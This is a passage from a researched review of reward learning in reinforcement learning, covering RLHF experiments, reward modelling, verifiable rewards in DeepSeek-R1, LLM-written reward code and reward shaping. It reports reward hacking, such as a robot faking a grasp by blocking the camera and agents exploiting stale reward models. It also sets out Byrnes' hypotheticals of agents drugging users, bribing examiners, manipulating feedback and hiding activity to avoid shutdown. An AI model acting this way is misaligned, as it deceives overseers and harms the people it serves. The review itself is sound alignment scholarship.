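The Atari results are more mixed. The baseline was a version of A3C that learned from the game's score. On BeamRider and Pong, agents with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched the baseline. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels learned more slowly but eventually came close. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, they never matched it but still improved a lot, often passing the first level of SpaceInvaders and scoring about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

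The 5,500 human labels usually worked as well as, or slightly worse than, 5,500 synthetic labels, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have been less effective because people make mistakes, different contractors may judge the same run differently, and contractors worked in bursts, so many labels covered the same narrow part of a game.

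In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Agents trained on synthetic labels came close to the baseline there, so the problem was probably the human labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. Human error cannot explain the shortfall in Breakout and SpaceInvaders, because agents trained on synthetic labels fell short too. Either the agents needed more labels or the reward model could not learn enough from them. DeepMind writes, more bluntly than Christiano and colleagues do, that the system failed to work at all in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout".

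Human labels did best in Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes a car, so A3C, which learned from the score, had almost nothing to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent they trained beat A3C. Its results were comparable to those of DQN, an older algorithm that also used the score. This shows that human judgements can make up for a sparse reward, but not that they outperform every algorithm trained on the score.

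Every result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robotics tasks and three in Atari. Reinforcement learning results often vary considerably between runs, so small gaps between human and synthetic labels mean little. Because time was short, one of the paper's authors labelled two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. Progress on Hopper was irregular because a contractor didn't keep to the usual labelling schedule.

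### Behaviour that nobody had coded

The method would be most useful for goals that have no reward function at all, so Christiano and colleagues trained three such behaviours.

The simulated Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons of clips, which people answered in less than an hour. According to OpenAI, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. OpenAI's hand-written reward formula for the same robot has no term for landing, but people comparing clips could prefer a good landing without anyone having to define one.

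The Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, where the game's score rewards passing other cars, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with them instead. It did so for a substantial part of each episode, though changes in the background disrupted this.

The authors gave the feedback for all three and judged the results by watching videos. That is hard to avoid when there is no score, but it doesn't show how well a newcomer's feedback would work. DeepMind notes that people may have to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number must fall before the method suits real-world problems.

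### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using synthetic labels.

On the robotics tasks, people would have had to make many more comparisons of single frames than of clips to get the same result. Longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time because people still needed a while to understand what they were looking at.

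The evidence for comparisons over numerical scores depends on the task. In the robot tasks, a model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned to predict each clip's exact total reward, probably because those totals vary so widely. In Atari, neither was consistently better. The main argument for comparisons there is that people found it easier to be consistent when choosing between clips than when scoring them.

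Choosing pairs on which the models disagreed was less useful than it sounds. On some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Removing the later labels caused the most revealing failure. When all the labels came from the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. DeepMind explains that once feedback stops, the model has to predict rewards for situations nobody has judged, and its predictions may be too high. People labelling later in training could have marked the rallies down.

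Christiano and colleagues conclude that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. A person can leave for hours but cannot give all the feedback in advance, which weakens the claim that a reward model makes the agent independent of the person teaching it.

### Reward modelling as a general programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed the same division of labour as a way to train agents for almost any task, from answering emails to running a business. A reward model is trained on people's feedback to represent what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The team, three of whom had worked on the 2017 experiments, see practical advantages in this approach because engineers can test the reward model separately from the policy and switch to a better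 learning algorithm without having to relearn people's goals.

They also argue against live training in which a person rates each action by its long-term value or advantage. To do that, the trainer has to know roughly what the best behaviour is, so the agent is unlikely to end up far better than people. Their example of what might be lost is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended and that turned a game in its favour. A trainer rating each move would presumably have disapproved of it, while someone judging only the outcome would not. But the labellers in the 2017 experiments saw clips of only one or two seconds. In a game as long as Go, such a clip would show a move but not the outcome, so the argument goes beyond what those experiments tested.

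One of the programme's two assumptions is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues think this is reasonable because most people learn what others want, and because machine learning already handles concepts that are hard to define, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog.

The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, it is easy to check that a round trip on a map visits every town exactly once, but finding such a trip can be very hard. They admit that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where a person has to know the answer to judge it. But they argue that if the agent must also explain its answer, the person only has to check the explanation.

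Judging an outcome can also be harder than it looks. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that helped people judge depth. People could then evaluate the grasp easily, but someone first had to notice that the original view was misleading them.

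Leike and colleagues suggest recursive reward modelling for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Agents trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading the whole book for every judgement would take far too long. Other agents therefore summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person uses their work to judge the novel. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the book, and people can train agents to do them through ordinary reward modelling. If nobody assesses some aspect of the book, the agent learning to write it may change that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones at the next stage.

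Leike and colleagues offer a simple proof that a suitable reward exists. If some set of behaviours avoids every problem the designer is worried about, rewarding the agent only while its history stays within that set will make an optimal agent behave well. The proof doesn't show that a model can learn this reward from a practical number of judgements, and most of the difficulties they list are about learning it. The model may need too much feedback, or be inaccurate in unfamiliar situations. The agent may exploit the model's errors, as agents did in Atari when researchers stopped updating the reward model. Some outcomes are too harmful to let happen even once for a person to label. Even with a correct reward, the agent may fail to learn the intended behaviour. Leike and colleagues called the exploitation of errors possibly the greatest weakness of the approach, and wrote that its success was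 not guaranteed.

### What its proponents have said since

The method soon moved beyond games. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), for instance, applied it to text summaries. Its originators have since become more specific about where they expect it to work. In January 2026 Jan Leike, one of them and by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions, including synthetic data for reward models, were very effective on the language models of the time. Leike called this working "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Leike's team had made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, and how to train systems whose actions people cannot follow remained unsolved.

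The assumption that evaluation is easy is most doubtful for those tasks. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues first made the comparison with computer science. Irving later co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which describes human judgement on such tasks as systematically flawed. Systematic errors are worse for a reward model than careless ones, because the 10% allowance for random answers doesn't correct a mistake that most people make in the same direction, and the model only learns that mistake more precisely from more labels.

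Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid for aligning AI with human values, because it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping people. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

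## The case for rewards computed by code or measured in the world

People can only reward what they recognise as good. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this limits how capable agents trained on human judgements can become. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing what it leads to. If an expert dismisses a health assistant's unusual exercise plan, the assistant learns not to propose such plans, even if this one would have worked.

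Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the agent acts. The health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor's reward could be the pupil's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could use a simulator's figures for tensile strength.

A person can also provide a grounded reward. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it tasted good is measuring a consequence of the recipe rather than prejudging it, as an expert does when scoring the recipe on paper.

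By this standard, some of the human feedback in the earlier experiments was grounded. The Deep TAMER trainers who waited to see how many pins fell were judging a result, and most of their agents eventually bowled better than the trainers did. The agents are therefore limited by what people can recognise, which may be well above what people can do. Leike and colleagues, who favour reward models, also want people to judge outcomes rather than single moves, so the two camps are closer on this point than they appear.

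Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In all these cases, though, somebody could state the goal exactly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards.

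### Letting people choose which measurements count

To do that, they propose letting people guide the choice of measurements. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to adjust the combination.

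Learning then happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises the current combination of measurements, so it can get a reward as often as the instruments can take a reading. At the upper level, the system changes the combination to make the user more satisfied. A small amount of human feedback could define the goal for a large amount of independent practice, and instruments would supply most of the reward signal. Silver and Sutton present this as a sketch and report no experiments with it.

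In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful future AI will be based on reinforcement learning, but thinks this plan would not make such AI do what people want. An agent that maximises a measurement has no reason to pursue what the measurement stands for. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

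Byrnes thinks the upper level would not help, because an agent could also force or manipulate people into reporting that they are satisfied. Suppose the system chooses weights for 100 measurements. If every combination of weights rewards dangerous behaviour once a capable agent maximises it, a better way of choosing between combinations makes no difference.

Engineers deal with such failures today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes calls this a great approach for now. But an agent that plans well enough would foresee being switched off and prepare for it, for instance by hiding what it was doing. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but nobody has found one yet.

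Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this objection. They expect people to correct a bad reward gradually, so that signs of human concern would change a paperclip-making agent's reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They also write that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said the idea still needed an enormous amount of research. Sutton has also questioned whether people should always keep control. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in 2023 that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary.

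Gradual correction works only if the agent leaves people free to object, and Byrnes doubts that it will. But this doubt is no reason to prefer a reward model fitted to human judgements, since an agent can manipulate those judgements too. Byrnes does consider today's language models less dangerous in this respect, but mainly because they learned their behaviour from human text.

### How a verifiable reward works

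In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether a result is correct. Researchers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek used these rewards to train a large language model. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned to predict text, trained it using only rewards computed by code, and called the result R1-Zero.

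For a mathematics question, training goes as follows.

1. The model writes 16 responses to the same question. Each has to set out its reasoning between two markers and then give a final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It adds a second reward, with the same weight, for following the format.
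3. The program works out how much better or worse each response did than the others.
4. Training makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

The third step uses the formula

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

where rᵢ is the reward for response i. This is another version of the advantage that COACH's designers saw in human feedback, with the group's average in place of V(s). Suppose all 16 responses follow the format but only four are right. The average for accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

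The reward is as sparse as the simple one for the hungry agent in the grid, but it works here because the model could already solve some of the problems. Before this training, it got 15.6% of the answers right on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Afterwards it got 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took its most common answer from several attempts at each question. Both later scores are far above the average for human competitors.

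Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and the program graded about 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million in total. A person who spent one minute on each response would need more than 40 years of full-time work.

A reward model could also have graded millions of responses, but Guo and colleagues decided against one for reasoning tasks because they had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the system. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with reward hacking by having people label new behaviour throughout training.

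### What the checks rely on

For programming problems, the grader runs the model's code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, explains where some of those tests came from. The team gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition websites that don't publish their full tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. The team used correct submissions to filter out invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. The automatic check therefore depends on solutions that people had already written.

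The mathematics questions depend on people too. All 26,000 came from exams and competitions and had known answers. The model could use any method to reach an answer, but it got no reward for solving a problem nobody had solved. The team also left out proofs, because it is difficult to tell whether they are correct. AlphaProof avoids both limits by writing its proofs in a formal language, which lets a program check them. A valid proof can then earn a reward even if nobody has proved the statement before.

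Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples of reasoning might limit a model, so they gave R1-Zero none after its initial training on text. The results don't settle whether they were right. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, while the final model, R1, which had also trained on worked examples, scored 78.8%. But R1 was slightly ahead on AIME, with 79.8%. The two models also differed in other parts of their training. And R1-Zero had already trained on a great deal of human reasoning, because its initial training included 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and e-books.

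### Where DeepSeek still used preference models

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, since its reward had no term to discourage this. For R1, the team added a reward term equal to the share of words in the intended language. The term made the model slightly worse at solving problems but made its reasoning easier to read. This is ordinary reward engineering, in which programmers turn a human preference into a formula.

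They had no such formula for a helpful reply or a good piece of writing, so they used two reward models. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

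R1's last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. The team used these preference rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks meant to reflect what users prefer. The coded rewards were still in use, so the gains can't all be attributed to the preference rewards. But earlier training aimed at reasoning had barely changed scores on such benchmarks, which suggests that the preference rewards produced much of the improvement.

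Guo and colleagues expect this kind of training to solve any task that a program can check reliably. They describe tasks like writing as an open challenge because dependable rewards for them are hard to build. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling reinforcement learning* similarly notes that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 improved most in areas with verifiable rewards.

### Who writes the graders

DeepSeek could draw on exams and competitions, which come with answers or judged solutions, but most office work has neither. To train an agent on office work, somebody has to build an environment, usually a simulated workplace with a set of tasks and a grader that checks whether the agent has completed each one.

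For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build environments. They report that mathematics and coding came first, but demand is now growing for tasks such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and using the sales software Salesforce. The interviewees named reward hacking as a top concern and said that preventing it takes extensive iteration, the same trial and error that Booth and colleagues found among reward designers. The interviewees also found it hard to hire more task builders without letting quality slip.

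Building RL environments has become an industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build their own, but Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that they need so many, and such complex ones, that they also buy from specialists. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, more than 35 companies sell them. Some sellers hire overseas developers to copy websites such as DoorDash, so that agents can practise ordering food. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

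Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that such spending makes sense because training on each task is itself expensive. The company assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400, and a lab that saved money by making the task badly would waste most of that. Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion, and its estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It attributes the figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but Guo and colleagues report 16, which would reduce the total to $600. Even so, a task that uses hundreds of dollars of computing time can justify several hours of a skilled person's work.

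Verifiable rewards therefore still require human labour. They replace the labeller, who judges what an agent did, with an engineer who has to work out in advance what a good result looks like and how an agent might fake one. The engineer's work is more reusable, since a grader can mark any number of attempts, but each new kind of task requires more engineering.

These environments also fall short of what Silver and Sutton described, because an agent that orders food on a copied website never learns whether anyone enjoyed the meal. Sutton is pursuing the original idea more directly. He and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

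### Reward code written by language models

If the main problem with engineered rewards is the effort of writing them, a language model might write them instead. *Eureka* (2023), a system that works in a loop, made this approach well known in robotics.

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate reward functions as code.
2. A separate agent trains on each one in a simulator.
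3. The system keeps the reward function whose agent did best.
4. The language model sees statistics from that training, including how each term of the reward changed, and writes a new set of candidates.

When GPT-4 wrote the rewards, Eureka matched or beat human-written rewards on every task in Isaac, a set of simulated robot problems, and on 15 of 20 dexterous-hand tasks. With the older GPT-3.5, it did worse but still reached the human level on most of the Isaac tasks. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so the language model was not simply copying what an expert would write.

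Eureka still needs a hand-coded measure of success to pick the best reward function. *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning, 2024) uses human preferences instead. After each round of training, the system makes a video of every agent and people rank the videos. The language model then receives the reward functions behind the best and worst videos as a good and a bad example, and writes new ones.

In ICPL, people's answers are used to choose between finished pieces of reward code, whereas in RLHF they train a reward model. A single ranking in ICPL can therefore decide the reward for an entire training run. ICPL replaces the engineered reward only in a very weak sense, since people define the goal and code computes all the rewards, but engineers can read that code and see what it counts.

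### The Reward Design Agent

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness in Eureka's loop. The language model receives only numbers, and quite different failures can produce the same numbers. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package there, which counted as success even though the robot had not pushed it gently as instructed.

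Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5, which can also interpret video. It splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a term for each subtask. After training, it uses videos of the agents to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explain what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the code, and repeats the process for five rounds.

In the package task, the robot first learned to push with its torso. GPT-5 noticed that its hands were barely touching the box, and changed the reward for pushing to

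forward-motion term × the smaller of left-hand and right-hand contact

A robot that keeps either hand off the box now earns nothing for moving it. OpenAI's backflip formula used multiplication in the same way.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with the rewards that experts had written for two existing benchmarks, and reported average results on 12 tasks in which a robot handles objects on a table.

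| Reward | Task success | Match with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On four harder tasks for a humanoid robot, agents trained with human-designed rewards succeeded only 8% of the time. Agents trained with RDA succeeded 42% of the time and those trained with Eureka slightly more often, but RDA's agents followed the instructions better, scoring 0.70 to Eureka's 0.47.

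The success rates are the stronger evidence, because they come from the benchmarks' own checks. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored how well the videos matched the instructions, and no people checked its scores. RDA had spent five rounds improving its rewards to satisfy a similar model, which may have given it an advantage over Eureka. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because RDA could try 20 reward functions on each table-top task and 40 on each humanoid task, while the experts' rewards were fixed from the start. When Lee and colleagues allowed RDA only one candidate per round on two of the tasks, its success rate fell from 1.0 to 0.20.

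Each candidate requires a full training run, so the method replaces an engineer's time with computing time. It also depends on a simulator that reports exact values, such as how firmly each hand is touching a box, which a real robot would need sensors to measure. It can still make the same mistakes as human designers. In a basketball task, RDA rewarded the humanoid for catching the ball, which consistently discouraged it from trying to throw the ball at the hoop.

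## The case for combining human feedback with coded rewards

In Tetris, agents that people trained with TAMER performed better at first, but programs that learned from the game's own objective did far better in the end. Knox and Stone concluded that the two signals complement each other. Human feedback gives the agent more information than a coded reward, but trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox and Stone call the coded reward flawless by definition, because it determines which behaviour counts as best. On this view, people should guide the agent early, and the coded reward should determine its final performance.

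The CoastRunners score was also flawless in this sense, yet it led the boat to go in circles. The argument therefore applies only to tasks that already have a trusted coded measure of success. For such tasks, Knox and Stone expected human guidance to help most when the agent must explore for a long time before it gets any useful reward.

### Adding reward without changing the goal

The simplest way to combine two reward signals is to add them, but this can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. As a simplified example, suppose a bicycle has to pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move earns −1, except the last one, into the goal, which earns 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward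 move between the four positions, a forward move earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1. The bicycle then gains 1 from every round trip between neighbouring positions, so it can earn more by never reaching the goal.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for steering away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

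In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add reward safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, it gets the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example nothing is discounted, so γ is 1. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, a move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now costs an extra 3.

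| Route | Coded reward | With the progress bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from the first position to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With potentials, every route from the first position to the goal collects the same extra 9, however many detours it includes. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters and pays it back when it leaves. Over a path of T steps from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards therefore add up to

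γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is 1, this is zero for any path that ends where it began. If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero on a long path, leaving −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best. Policies that are near-optimal under the shaped reward are also near-optimal under the original one. Knox and Stone add that, under a few assumptions, no other kind of fixed shaping function can guarantee this.

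The guarantee does not cover the speed of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potentials have the same effect on an agent's updates as starting it with higher estimates for promising states. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), how much this helps depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the coded reward. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed over ordinary shaping, though training was much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms.

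### Whether human signals meet the condition

People's approval does not usually take this form. A trainer who gives 2 for each step towards a door would have to give −2, not −1, for each step away. Praise and blame would have to cancel out around every loop the agent could make, and a person pressing keys cannot keep track of that.

One kind of feedback would be safe to add. MacGlashan and colleagues think that people's signals resemble the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). This equals the expected value of

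R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where R is the coded reward. The last two terms are a shaping reward with V as the potential. Adding the advantage to the coded reward would therefore amount to doubling the coded reward and shaping it, and neither step changes the best policy. But people's feedback matched the advantage only loosely in the virtual dog experiment, and V changes as the agent learns.

Knox and Stone mostly avoided the condition by letting the trainer's influence fade, so that only the coded reward counts in the end.

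### Eight ways to use a trainer's model

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone used models of two trainers from the earlier Mountain Car sessions, one typical and the other the best of the 19. The learning algorithm, Sarsa, keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from each action. It learned from the coded reward of −1 per step while using one trainer's model, Ĥ, in one of eight ways. Knox and Stone ran each 500-episode test at least 30 times.

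| How the agent used the trainer's model | Total reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|
| Added Ĥ to Q when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best |
| Took the trainer's preferred action with a probability that faded from 1 | Second best |
| Added Ĥ to the coded reward, with a fading weight | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Added Ĥ to Q everywhere, permanently | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Trained Q to match Ĥ before learning began | Not consistently better |
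| Turned Ĥ into a potential for each state | Little effect |
| Gained an extra action, "do what the trainer prefers" | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
| Received Ĥ as an extra input | Worse than Sarsa alone |

The two best methods change only which actions the agent tries, leaving the coded reward and the learning rule alone. After 1,000 episodes, the better version of Sarsa alone still needed about 99 steps to reach the top. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it at 500 episodes also beat that figure. Knox and Stone's charts show no average below 90 steps, so the final improvement was less than a tenth. With the best trainer's model, only the two best methods earned more total reward than an agent that simply did what the trainer preferred.

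Early guidance can also backfire if Q starts out too high, because the agent lowers its estimate for each action it tries. Following the trainer's advice therefore lowers the estimates for the advised actions, and the agent starts to prefer actions the trainer would have avoided. The combinations worked better when Q started at about −120, close to what a good policy achieves.

Knox and Stone suspect that the potential had little effect because people's signals show which action is better in a state, but not which state is better. Wiewiora's result suggests another reason. A potential for each state raises the starting estimates of all the actions there equally, so it doesn't affect which one the agent tries first.

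The 2010 results somewhat overstate the benefit of the combinations, because Knox and Stone tried several settings for each method and reported the best. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested the four successful methods over a range of settings and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The same two methods performed best. Adding the trainer's model to the reward made no significant difference on the new task, even at its best setting.

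They also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning from the coded reward. The trainer's influence rose in situations where the trainer had recently given feedback and faded elsewhere. Agents with this help did better than Sarsa alone, and they earned more reward over the whole run when training began in the first episode than when it began after 20 or 25. This fits the idea that people help most early on, although starting early also gives the agent more episodes to benefit from the help. One of the researchers did all the training, with three runs per condition.

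### Fifty untrained people

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, tried the combination on harder tasks with 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms. People rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale instead of pressing keys. The system shifted the ratings back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added each rating to the game's reward for that step. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the person's ratings. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for another ten.

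The agents played three games. In a version of Bowling, the reward was the number of pins hit. In Find Treasure, the agent searched a maze it could only partly see, with a reward of 10 for finding the treasure and −1 for every step. Hide-and-Seek used the same rewards, but the goal was to catch a moving opponent.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with DDPG, a standard algorithm that learned from the game's reward alone, and with a version of Deep TAMER that they adapted to continuous actions. In the two maze games, they also trained agents on a hand-written dense reward for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to it. They treated these agents' performance as an upper limit on what GUIDE could achieve.

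| Compared with | Bowling | Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, game reward only | GUIDE slightly ahead | GUIDE's success rate up to 30% higher |
| Continuous Deep TAMER, human feedback only | About the same | GUIDE's success rate up to 50% higher |
| Hand-written dense reward | Not tested | GUIDE behind, but closer with the better trainers |

Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in the maze games. It also reached DDPG's level in half the training time. That is good evidence that ten minutes of feedback from an ordinary person can improve on training with a sparse reward alone. GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER is harder to interpret because GUIDE had both the game's reward and finer-grained feedback, and either could explain the lead.

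People seem to have helped mainly by encouraging exploration. After two minutes of feedback, agents guided by the 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests were exploring the treasure maze faster than the DDPG agents, which caught up later in training. Knox and Stone would have predicted this pattern, in which human guidance matters most before the agent has found much reward on its own.

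Zhang and colleagues added the ratings to the reward without using potentials or fading the ratings out, so an agent could in principle linger to collect approval. The rewards in the maze games discourage this. A rating adds at most 1 per step and each step subtracts 1, so an agent that lingers can at best break even while delaying the 10 points for the treasure. In a game without a time penalty, it could gain reward by lingering.

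### Turning ratings into votes

Ji and Chen reused the ratings from these sessions. Each person's ratings were inconsistent over time, so the two compared only ratings given within five seconds of each other. Each five-second window contains ten short stretches of behaviour, or 45 pairs. In each pair, the system counts the stretch with the higher rating as preferred, or counts the pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model then learns from these comparisons, as it would in RLHF, and guides the agent after the person has left.

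With the 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests, this approach beat GUIDE's own simulated trainer in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, because some people's ratings were too unreliable to learn from one person at a time.

Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained new models on the share of votes for each side. Agents trained with the new models did better than GUIDE, whichever group of people had first guided them. In both maze games, they also beat agents trained on the hand-written dense reward.

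That reward was a simple rule about exploration and distance, and the designers might have improved it with more work. The result still shows that many untrained people can jointly produce a better dense reward than the one the researchers wrote. However, the vote drew on 500 minutes of feedback per maze game, so it does not show that ten minutes of one person's time can beat an expert.

### Correcting a reward instead of replacing it

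In GUIDE people's feedback supplements a sparse reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a rough dense reward and use comparisons to correct it. The agent's reward is

r = r⁰ + r′

where r⁰ is the prior, a reward that exists before training, and r′ is the correction, which comes from a neural network. The network learns from comparisons using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues' reward model, but with r⁰ already included in each clip's total. It only has to learn what the prior gets wrong. Its output stays between −1 and 1, so the system scales down any prior with a much larger spread, which the network could not otherwise correct.

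The prior can come from a programmer's guess, a language model or demonstrations. For a robot arm pressing a button, a programmer might penalise the distance from the hand to the button and from the button to its target position. In two of the simulated tasks, agents trained on priors alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained on the same priors with a learned correction reached 100%.

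A prior also makes label errors less damaging. Cao and colleagues randomly reversed some of the synthetic labels in the button task and compared the final success rates.

| Source of the reward | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With a hand-written prior | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With a prior written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With a prior learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

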